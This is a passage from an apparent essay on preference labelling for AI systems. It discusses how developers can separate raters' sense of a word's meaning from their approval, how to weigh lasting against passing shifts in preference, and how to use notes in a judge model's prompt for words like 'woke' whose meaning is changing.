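This reply works well for meanings and less well for approval. An ordinary preference label does not separate the two. Developers could separate them by asking raters both how the person addressed would take the word and whether the answer is good. They could then act quickly on responses to the first question, but change what they reward only after the new preference had lasted through several rounds of labelling and appeared in more than one group. That would filter out many fads and short campaigns, but not a long campaign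 that changed people's minds.

Even when a change in preference lasts, the newer preference is not necessarily the one to follow. Keswani and colleagues distinguish changes caused by reflection from those caused by tiredness or inattention, and note that people's choices alone do not show which kind of change has occurred. They also ask whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither when people's views really have changed. Asking raters for their reasons would help, but someone would still have to decide which reasons count.

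If a word has become a way to bully children, a year is too long to wait to confirm that the new sense will last. A note in the judge's prompt is a reasonable stopgap, because the developer can delete it if the new sense fades, whereas a preference learned in training is much harder to remove. The note may have less effect on a familiar word than on a new one, as the Korean experiments with definitions suggested, so the developer should check that it changes the judge's scores. A word like "woke" may have no single current meaning, so a note that records both the approving and the derisive use, and who tends to use each, would be more accurate than one that includes only the more common use that month.
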